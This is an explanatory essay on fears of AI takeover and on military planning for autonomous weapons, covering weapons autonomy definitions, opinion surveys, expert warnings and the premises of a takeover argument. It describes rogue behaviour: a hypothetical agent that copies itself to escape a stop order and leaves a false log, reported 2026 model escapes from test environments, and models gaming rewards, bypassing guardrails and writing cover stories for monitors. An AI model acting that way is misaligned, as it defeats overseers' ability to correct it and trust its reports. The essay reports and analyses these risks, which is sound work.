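# Fear of an AI takeover and military planning for autonomous systems

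## What is feared and what counts as planning for it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. The best-known depiction is in James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator* and its sequels, in which the machines begin as an American defence project. People therefore associate the fear with armed forces in particular, which own the weapons, are buying more autonomous ones, and would presumably do the fighting if the machines attacked. The answer to whether armed forces plan for a takeover depends a good deal on what one takes the danger to be.

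In the films, a company builds a computer network, Skynet, for the commands that run America's nuclear bombers and air defences. In the second film, from 1991, Congress passes a funding bill, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, and humans stop making decisions about strategic defence. The network learns fast and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, and Skynet attacks Russia with nuclear weapons, knowing that Russia will fire back at the United States. In the third film, the heroes set out to destroy Skynet's core but find that it has none, because the program has spread across thousands of computers.

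Without the time travel and the cyborgs, the story rests on four premises:

1. A military gives a network control of weapons, nuclear ones among them.
2. The network forms aims that nobody gave it.
3. It resists shutdown.
4. People cannot regain control.

One premise can be true without the others. The first is something people budget for and schedule, and an armed force could do it and live with the result for decades without the second ever coming true. The second and third concern how software behaves, and office software with no access to weapons could satisfy both. The fourth depends on practical matters such as how many copies are running, who can reach the power supply and how soon anyone notices. Since the film's ending needs all four, a precaution that worked against any one of them would prevent it, but the other three could still be true. For example, a rule that keeps humans in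 control of launching nuclear weapons bears on the first premise but not the second.

### Autonomy and the human in the loop

Autonomy in a weapon means something much narrower than it does in the films. Under the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not just any tanks of a given model.

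So the dividing line is who picks the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, likewise explains that the definitions depend on the operator's role, not the weapon's technical sophistication, so a crude machine can count as autonomous when a more advanced one doesn't. The distinction is less clear in use. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for stray tanks, it is hard to say whether an operator selected those targets.

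Writers on the subject more often speak of a loop of decisions, with the human in it, on it or out of it.

When a weapon has a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 worked this way. The Switchblade is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. An operator flew it, chose the target, and gave up control only for the final dive, when onboard guidance could keep it on that target even if the radio link failed.

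A human on the loop can watch an attack and stop it but does not have to approve it. The Pentagon counts weapons supervised this way as autonomous and calls them operator-supervised systems. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out the whole mission while a person supervises. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. By his account, users operate the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon, although it is capable of more autonomy.

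When a human is out of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack once the system is active. The Israeli Harpy, from the early 1990s, is arguably an example because it detects, attacks and destroys enemy radar transmitters. The Russian V2U, deployed in February 2025, may be a newer one. According to Just Security, it can reportedly find, choose and strike a target with no operator. Specialists do not all agree about the V2U. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, write in *Defining Autonomy* that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that the V2U comes closest, but they later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

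The Altius's place in this scheme depends on an instruction to its users, so a commander could move it from human "in the loop" to human "on the loop" without changing the airframe. US policy allows such choices because its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a person to approve each attack.

### Four meanings of loss of control

People in this debate use "loss of control" for at least four different things.

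An *unintended engagement* is a weapon's use of force against people or things that its operators did not mean to attack. Suppose an air-defence crew sets its battery to fire automatically at incoming missiles. A friendly jet descends steeply, the software misidentifies it as a missile, and the battery fires. The battery has no aim of its own and worked as designed, but it acted on a wrong identification. The crew can switch it off a second later, but that is too late to save the pilot.

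*Loss of control to an outsider* means that an enemy, a hacker or some other unauthorised party takes over a system or disables it. Suppose enemy technicians break into the radio link of an armed drone, lock out its pilot and fly it back at the base it came from. Someone has full control of the drone throughout, first the pilot and then the enemy. The Pentagon's first autonomy rules, from 2012, used the words "loss of control" for this danger. An official who says the department has worked on loss of control for more than a decade may therefore be truthfully describing its work against hackers. The phrase is also used when no outsider is involved. CNAS (2021), another Washington think tank, proposed principles to reduce the chance of "loss of control of the system or unintended engagements", wording that separates loss of control from unintended engagements.

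A system shows *rogue behaviour* when it pursues an aim its operators did not set and evades or resists correction. Suppose a software agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, keeps a base supplied with fuel. An officer orders it to stop, but it has already passed the remaining fuel orders to a copy of itself on another server, so the deliveries continue while the log shows the task as closed. The deliveries now serve an aim that nobody in charge holds, and the agent has evaded correction. An agent that misunderstood its orders but stopped when told to would be faulty, not rogue. AI takeover is the extreme case of rogue behaviour, far beyond this example.

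*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Suppose a program gives a targeting staff 400 suggestions in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each. In the first week the officers reject one in ten. By the sixth month they approve everything, because the program is usually right and the queue is long. The official procedure has not changed, and a human is still in the loop for every strike. But the officers have gradually stopped exercising their own judgement, without any single event that anyone would report.

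An off switch helps distinguish the four cases. The battery's switch works, but too late to save the jet. The enemy controls the drone's switch. The fuel agent has made its switch useless. The targeting staff's switch works, but nobody thinks to use it. Better sensors would help in the first case and better encryption in the second, but neither would help with the targeting staff.

Actual incidents can combine these kinds. If the battery's crew had to confirm the shot and did so because the screen showed a missile, automation bias led to an unintended engagement. The films combine them too. Skynet's revolt is rogue behaviour, but people first hand strategic defence to the computer because it performs so well, which looks more like the case of the targeting staff on a national scale.

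### Autonomous weapons and general models

A weapon's autonomy and a model's general intelligence are separate properties, but the films present them as one. The Harpy is autonomous but not generally intelligent. It homes in on radar signals, and it could not scheme to avoid a recall order because it has no concept of its operators. The reason to fear such a weapon is that it might hit the wrong transmitter.

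A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, has the second property without the first. It can write programs, draw up plans and discuss the people who give it instructions, but in most offices it controls no weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Pentagon officials use AI tools to write the reports Congress requires, which numbered about 1,400 in 2020. Rogue behaviour there would spoil some reports, but it would be harder to rule out in advance than a fault in a Harpy. Scharre (2023), in notes on the directive, pointed out that deep learning, the technique behind today's models, took off only in 2012, the year of the original rules, and that such systems are often opaque and hard to explain.

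Something like Skynet needs both properties, either in one system or in two connected ones. The US government is now building such connections. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders agencies to give their national security staff wide and prompt access to the leading frontier models. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from the same month, describes a Pentagon push to use AI-powered systems in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran.

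None of this lets a model fire a weapon, but the two properties can be combined in small steps. A model might begin by summarising intelligence reports. Later it might rank possible targets for an officer to choose from, then pair each target with a drone and give the officer the list to approve. Finally, to save time, the officer might approve a whole class of targets in advance. Nobody has altered the drones, and each one still strikes only what it is ordered to strike. But the software now selects targets and the drones engage them with no further action by an operator, so together they form an autonomous weapon system.

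Bondar and Mande press this argument in the CSIS analysis. They want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any agent that can select and engage targets, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one. Their example of commanding software is Delta, a Ukrainian battlefield system that combines data from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors with reports from civilians. Delta does not make lethal decisions today, but they expect software of this type to do so eventually. They want the United States to move faster on autonomy, so a general dislike of the weapons cannot explain their worry about the definition.

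The directive currently excludes cyber tools and any system that is not a weapon. NOTUS slightly overstates the gap when it writes that the directive does not cover the use and specific testing of AI, because the Pentagon requires tests of AI inside a weapon. That requirement does not extend to a general model that only advises. Just Security finds it unclear where "agentic warfare" would fit in the Pentagon's categories. The company Scale AI uses that term for AI systems that plan military actions and carry them out in several steps.

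### Five marks of a planning concern

Institutions talk about many dangers that they do nothing about. A danger is a planning concern when an institution names it, assigns it to an office, funds the work, tests for it and has a procedure to handle it.

A plan has to name what is feared specifically enough that people could tell whether it had happened. "AI risk" is too vague, but "an agent that continues after a stop order" would do. The June memorandum partly meets this standard. It requires AI systems to have controllability, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, and steerability, the ability to shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. A system that lacked both would be close to rogue. But the memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" concerns degraded performance and lost or leaked data,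 including malfunctions and attacks. The fuel agent fits that definition badly because it performs flawlessly and leaks nothing.

Assignment means that a particular person must answer for the result. The Pentagon has done this for a new military command for drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November from Owen West and Max Strasiser, the two officials in charge of setting up the command. The memo gives them until 31 December to confer with Congress about the command's powers and until 7 January 2027 to nominate a commander, and the command is to begin work by 1 October 2027. This memo is about using autonomous systems, and a comparable one about losing control of them would be strong evidence of planning. An office's rank also matters. In 2025 the Pentagon moved its Chief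 Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had answered directly to the deputy secretary, into the research and engineering branch. Some analysts warned that the move could leave the office's work overlooked, but its acting principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it helps the office move faster.

Funding means money for this danger specifically, not for AI in general. A test counts if someone deliberately stages the danger and the system could fail. Firing at decoys, for example, doesn't test whether an agent obeys a stop order. A response procedure specifies in advance who gives the stop order, what they disconnect and what they try if that fails.

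The five marks may be too strict, because a safeguard against one danger may protect against another. A physical disconnect that engineers installed to stop hackers will also stop a rogue agent, unless the agent has copied itself elsewhere. The marks may also be too lax, since an institution can meet all five with a small budget and an exercise that nobody fails. These are reasons to treat planning as a matter of degree and to assess it separately for each of the four meanings, because an armed force may have all five marks for hijacked drones and none for rogue agents.

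### What public sources cannot show

Governments keep their war plans secret, and they are starting to keep some of their rules for AI secret too. Trump's memorandum calls for a classified annex within 90 days and for standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels". According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing weapons that work with the human out of the loop. Congress requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of such weapons until the end of 2029, but only the defence committees must receive it. The memo on the new command became public only because a reporter obtained it. Trump also ordered a revision of the autonomy directive by early September 2026, but no new text seems to have appeared by early December, so outsiders still work from the 2023 version.

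It is therefore easier to confirm from the public record that a mark is present than that it is absent. Even a mark that is present is limited evidence, since a published rule does not prove that units follow it. How much a missing mark should count depends on which one it is. A sensible military would hide its procedure for shutting down its own systems, because an enemy who learned it would use it, so the lack of a public procedure is hardly evidence that nobody is planning. A military has much less reason to hide the name of a danger, or the office that deals with it, when it already publishes both for hackers and malfunctions. If public documents contain no name for rogue behaviour and no office responsible for it, that is modest evidence that nobody is planning for it.

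## Surveys of the public, AI researchers and military officers

Most Americans say they worry that AI could threaten human survival. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University asked adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In total, 73% said they were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

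A question that contains both "could" and "potentially" is easy to agree with. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand can truthfully say they are somewhat concerned about it. A threat to human survival also doesn't have to be an AI takeover. It could be a terrorist designing a virus with the help of a chatbot that obeys him throughout. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. So about a third of Americans put something like rogue behaviour first, though the rest do not necessarily dismiss it. In the same month, most respondents to the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

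Other pollsters have asked different questions and got lower numbers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. YouGov asked Americans about technology in general instead of AI. Outside the United States, Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey from early October 2025. Research Co.'s *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025) reports an online survey from about a month earlier.

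| Pollster and country | Subject of the question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac University, US | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, US | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, US | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% say likely |
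| Roy Morgan, Australia | Whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years | 25% say yes, up from 20% in 2023 |
| Research Co., Canada | Whether AI is a threat or an opportunity for humanity | 50% say threat, 37% opportunity |

YouGov's number is surprisingly low. Technology includes nuclear weapons as well as AI, so at least as many people should fear that some technology will end the human race as fear that AI will. Yet Quinnipiac's share for AI is 32 points higher than YouGov's for any technology. Part of the reason may be that Quinnipiac phones random numbers, while YouGov surveys a panel that people sign up for. But YouGov also asked about something that "will" happen, and many people evidently think that AI might threaten humanity without thinking that any technology will end it.

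The way a poll recruits respondents can greatly affect its results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026), a comparison of surveys for the statistics site Our World in Data, excludes every poll that used an opt-in online panel. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. The five surveys Roser kept all use random samples, and in each of them more Americans view AI negatively than positively. The size of the gap depends on the wording. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. None of these general questions is about takeover, but they show that the extinction polls reach people who already think badly of AI and may be ready to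 agree with any alarming statement about it.

People who call extinction likely do not always treat it as urgent. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI off that list. They may think the danger is far away or that no politician can do anything about it, or they may not fully mean what they told the pollster. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The top three answers were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%), and AI was not among them.

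The fear has also become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups have seen the same technology improve, so something else is probably affecting their answers.

People agree more on what the government should do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center ran from 24 to 28 September. Of those polled, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence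 is developing too fast*). But "human control" could mean a working off switch or laws that bind the companies. The answer fits all four meanings of loss of control, so we can't tell from it which one people had in mind.

### Objections to autonomous weapons

People polled about the weapons themselves express different worries. In December 2018 the research company Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, and 61% opposed them while 22% supported them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for the poll, and Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinates the campaign, released the results. Of the opponents, 66% said that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% said that they would be unaccountable. Neither reason has much to do with takeover, and the moral objection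 would apply even to a weapon that always obeyed and never hit the wrong target.

Americans were more evenly divided on a related question in the March edition of Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a phone survey of 1,397 adults. In it, 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Quinnipiac did not say whether an officer would approve the AI's choices, so some opponents may have imagined a machine acting alone, while some supporters imagined a person approving its choices. The youngest adults were opposed by 69% to 24%, while the oldest were in favour by 47% to 32%.

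Opinion also differed by party, with Republicans supporting AI target selection by 56% to 27% and Democrats opposing it by 72% to 20%. Yet Republicans want AI under human control about as much as Democrats do. If roughly eight in ten Republicans want human control and 56% support AI target selection, at least a third of Republicans must hold both views, though this is approximate because the figures come from separate polls. Those people apparently think a machine that picks targets for the US military can still be under human control.

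The same split appeared in views of a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic wanted to keep its tools out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In a poll from 6 to 9 March, YouGov (2026) found that 44% of Americans thought AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools, while 25% thought the military should be able to use them any way it wanted. Democrats sided with the companies by 64% to 10%, and Republicans with the military by 47% to 24%. Some respondents' answers surely reflected their opinion of the administration more than their opinion of the software.

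If people object to machines killing only because machines make mistakes, their objection should fade as the machines improve. A YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adults, conducted from 31 March to 2 April, offers some indirect evidence. Of those who rated AI as a driver, 54% thought it worse than professionals today, but only 41% thought it would still be worse in ten years. For complex ethical decisions, the share barely moved, from 58% to 56%. People seem to expect AI to get better at driving but not at making ethical decisions. They also trust it less with ethical decisions (23% trust it a fair amount or a great deal) than with providing accurate information (47%).

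The experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a 2023 article in *Security Studies*, had a contrasting result. It tested how far Americans' views of "killer robots" depend on worries about accidents, responsibility and human dignity. Attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people believed the weapons to be compared with human-operated ones, and there was limited evidence that concern for dignity made people oppose them. The two results are compatible. A moral principle is an attractive choice when a pollster offers a list of reasons, but many of the people who choose it may change their minds if they learn that the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. An official who wanted their support would do better to reduce unintended engagements than to make moral arguments.

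### What films do to opinion

Both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons have assumed that films affect public opinion. Campaigners use the phrase "killer robots" to draw attention, and their opponents accuse them of using pop culture to scare people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the assumption on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and summarised the results in Good Authority, a political science site. They showed respondents a list of hit films and series, several of them with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample got the list before the questions on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds, and half got it afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers.

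Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the most devoted science fiction viewers opposed the weapons more, and their opposition was stronger still if the film questions came first. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Carpenter had already found that support for a campaign against the weapons stayed the same whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons.

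Young and Carpenter conclude that campaigners' language probably isn't what turns people against the weapons. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about the influence of films. Fans may oppose the weapons because of what they have watched, but people who already distrust machines may also enjoy films in which machines turn on their makers. The effect of the reminder on fans is better evidence, because question order did not depend on people's taste in films. However, a short reminder can't be used to measure the effect of forty years of Terminator films, because the people who got no reminder have lived through the same forty years. Measuring that would require a control group of Americans who had never heard of the Terminator. The questions were also about weapons, whereas Skynet has more to do with AI takeover, and the films might well have more influence on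 what people think about takeover.

### Protecting troops and matching an enemy

Arguments for autonomous weapons change public opinion more than the label does. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) asked a baseline group a version of a question from Carpenter's 2013 survey, without any context, and found about as much opposition as Carpenter had. Other groups first read context on matters such as protecting US troops and military effectiveness. Some people read that autonomous weapons were more effective than other weapons, while others read that they were not. The rest of the survey was the same for every group, so Horowitz could attribute differences between the groups to the context. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

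An enemy's autonomous weapons seem to have a similar effect. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, quotes Horowitz as saying that people's moral qualms go away when adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology.

Carpenter objected to Horowitz's method. Human Rights Watch had argued that autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "public conscience", and she thought that a survey which prompts people with arguments could not measure that conscience. She also complained that all the prompts favoured the weapons. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had tried to measure only whether context changes opinion, not the public conscience. He conceded that no group had read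 that the weapons were definitely worse than others, and expected that reading this would increase opposition. He also pointed out that any survey on autonomous weapons has the problem that people who oppose all weapons will oppose these too, whatever they think of autonomy.

Horowitz used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), so the exact size of his effects may not hold for the whole country. But his method is better than a plain poll for predicting what voters would tolerate in a war, because a government that wanted autonomous weapons would certainly tell people that the weapons save soldiers' lives, and would mention the enemy. It is less clear whether the same arguments would overcome fear of rogue behaviour, because a weapon that might turn on its owner does not obviously protect the troops.

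### Researchers and officers

AI researchers have answered questions that are much more directly about takeover. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause such an outcome. The public makes the same kind of error about AI and technology in general, so expertise evidently doesn't stop the wording of a question from affecting people's answers.

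The medians had changed little by 2023. AI Impacts got the same 5% and 10% in 2022, and in its first survey, from 2016, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The answers are also three years old and predate most of what AI can do now.

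Carpenter (2013) surveyed Americans and found that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public did. Active-duty troops opposed them most. However, active-duty troops are a small part of any national sample, and in 2013 the weapons were mostly hypothetical.

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, has since surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, as well as cadets. He described AI-enabled systems that differed in how much human oversight they had and in whether they were for tactical or strategic use, and asked about trust and support separately. An officer may support adopting a system that he does not trust, which Lushenko calls a "trust paradox". This is less paradoxical if the officer expects the enemy to have such a system too. Accepting an untrusted system for that reason could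 still cause trouble later, because the officer would need some way to catch its errors during a battle.

The public's 73% is a share of people and the researchers' 5% is a probability, so comparing them does not show that the people who understand AI are far calmer. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at exactly 5%, Quinnipiac might record all of them as concerned, since one in twenty is a terrible chance of extinction, while The Argument might record none of them as thinking extinction likely. YouGov's survey on technology comes closer to a fair comparison because everyone answered the same question. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% worried that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. Most of the industry group were presumably not AI researchers, but working in the industry does not seem to have reassured them.

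The groups also have different drawbacks in mind, if any. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, but most people would notice little effect from slower development. An officer who turns down an autonomous weapon may have to send a platoon instead. Horowitz's respondents became more willing to accept the weapons when they had to consider that kind of choice, so officers may accept them more readily than civilians while fearing them just as much. Officers' answers to Carpenter and Lushenko's questions about weapons and trust don't show whether they fear a takeover, because an officer who distrusts a targeting system may simply expect it to hit the wrong target.

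## The warnings of Hawking, Musk and later experts

Stephen Hawking gave his best-known warning about AI on 2 December 2014, when the BBC asked him about his new speech software, which learned how he thought and suggested the words he might want next. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he found the existing, primitive AI very useful but feared a machine that could match or surpass people. Such a machine would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". Elon Musk had already called AI "our biggest existential threat".

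Hawking did not mention weapons or armies in these remarks, or call for any action. His word "superseded" could mean a war, but it could also mean that machines gradually do everything better and people stop mattering.

Less than eight months later, Hawking and Musk both signed a letter about a different danger, autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned that these would be feasible "within years, not decades" and predicted a global arms race if any major power pushed ahead with them. According to a copy from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015), 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 others signed it, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This would exempt purely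 defensive weapons and any weapon under meaningful human control, though the letter does not define "meaningful". The researchers also feared that AI weapons would turn the public against their field.

In 2017 Musk signed another joint letter, this time with other founders of robotics and AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) addresses the states that belong to a treaty restricting particular weapons. It adds two dangers, wars at speeds that humans cannot comprehend and weapons that hackers have taken over. It implores the states to find a way to protect everyone but never uses the word "ban". The organisers' announcement, Conn's *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (2017), did use it, and Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than its press release. The UN's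 expert group on autonomous weapons was due to meet for the first time the next day, but the meeting was cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions.

In July 2018, Musk and Russell went further by pledging, with about 2,400 other people, not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons (Future of Life Institute, 2018).

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement does not explain how AI would cause extinction or call for any particular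 law. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for new institutions and for as much effort as the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed both the 2017 letter and the 2023 statement, as did Russell. Although these documents share many signatories, they make two separate arguments, and either could be sound even if the other failed. In the takeover argument, a machine more capable than people pursues aims that conflict with ours. In the arms-race argument, people kill one another with cheap autonomous weapons that follow their instructions.

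### The takeover argument

Hawking gave only an outline of the takeover argument. A fuller version needs four premises:

1. People will build AI that is more capable than they are at nearly everything, including designing better AI.
2. At least one such system will have aims that conflict with human interests.
3. Its makers will not notice or correct this in time.
4. The system will be able to turn its ability into lasting power over people.

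Sceptics once answered the prediction about capability by saying that such machines were a long way off. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC in 2014 that nobody was close to having the computing power or algorithms for full AI, though he expected it within a few decades. That objection has since weakened. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the companies' internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, but that an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

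A better objection is that mathematics suits machines unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a model can fail thousands of times and try again. Nobody can practise overthrowing a government that way. But a machine could start with a narrower skill. Hawking's fear depends mainly on a machine being good at designing AI, and much of that work also consists of running an experiment, scoring it and running another. Mills lists AI research among the fields where the internal models have advanced rapidly.

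An AI model may develop aims that conflict with its makers' because of how it is trained. Better performance alone need not have this effect, since making a spam filter better at catching spam would not make it try to leave its server. But developers shape a modern model's aims through reinforcement learning rather than writing them in line by line. The model tries things and gets rewards for passing tests. Mills describes models that become better at gaming those rewards as they grow more capable, and that bypass safety guardrails when cheating earns a higher score. Such a model may learn to pursue the score instead of the good work the score was supposed to measure.

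Cheating by AI systems is a real conflict between their aims and those of humans, but so far a small one. A takeover requires an aim that lasts beyond a single task and that human control would obstruct. Evidence of cheating makes such an aim only somewhat more likely.

The strongest reason to expect people to correct a bad AI system in time is that weaker systems will probably misbehave first. Engineers can learn from these small failures, as aircraft engineers learn from crashes, before any system is strong enough to do lasting damage. Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies noticed the breaches, paused some evaluations and added monitoring.

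This kind of learning works only while people can see the failures. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Even when people see a fault, they may not know how to fix it. A researcher quoted in another Fortune report (2026) said the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

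Even an ill-intentioned and undetected system would still have to gain power, and intelligence alone does not confer it. The most intelligent people rarely rule their countries, and software also depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. But a program that can copy itself, work day and night and break into other computers has advantages that no intelligent person has. It could pay people to do physical work or deceive them into it, or people might already have put it in charge of the relevant machinery. Still, the premise that such a system could gain power has the least evidence behind it, and the models that broke into other computers in 2026 were very far from governing anyone.

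None of the four premises requires a military system. The models that escaped in 2026 were in tests run by civilian companies, and a takeover could begin there too. Armed forces might become involved only later, if the system broke into their networks or a government asked them to help stop it. Weapons would make it easier for a machine to gain power, but money and control of essential computers might be enough.

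A defence ministry could therefore keep perfect control of all its weapons and still do little about this danger, because the rogue system would come from outside, much as a foreign hacker does. Its most useful preparations would probably be good network defences and an agreement with the AI companies about whom they should call, and how soon, when a model escapes.

### The arms-race argument

The letters of 2015 and 2017 describe a disaster that could happen without any machine disobeying orders. This scenario assumes that autonomous weapons are feasible. Michael Horowitz, who ran the 2016 survey experiments and later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the autonomy directive, thinks people forget how old such weapons are. He told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. One is the Phalanx, a ship's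 gun that an operator can set to fire at incoming missiles automatically. One could therefore object that the world has had autonomous weapons for forty years without the disaster the letters describe.

The 2015 letter, however, was about a different kind of weapon, such as an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. A gun mounted on a warship cannot go out and search for people. Some newer weapons are closer to the quadcopter. Horowitz describes Ukrainian drones that can finish an attack without the pilot if Russian jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre.

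The next premise is that once one major power pushes ahead, the others will follow. States have sometimes held back, and the letter cites the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers. Its signatories would reply that they are asking for such a treaty. An objection that is harder for them to answer is that the race has already begun, so a ban would restrain only the countries that obeyed it. However, this objection is to the remedy and accepts the premise. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, also accepts the premise. In the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, a speech from January 2026, he said that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future".

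The letter also predicts that the weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough to reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. Terrorists can already buy drones and fly them by hand, but each of those drones needs a pilot and a radio link that defenders can jam. One person might launch a thousand autonomous drones at once, and jamming the radio would not stop them. Good target recognition is harder to obtain. Horowitz describes algorithms trained on "a very exquisite dataset" of something specific, such as Russian tanks. A warlord is unlikely to have such a dataset, but would not need one to kill everyone in a village.

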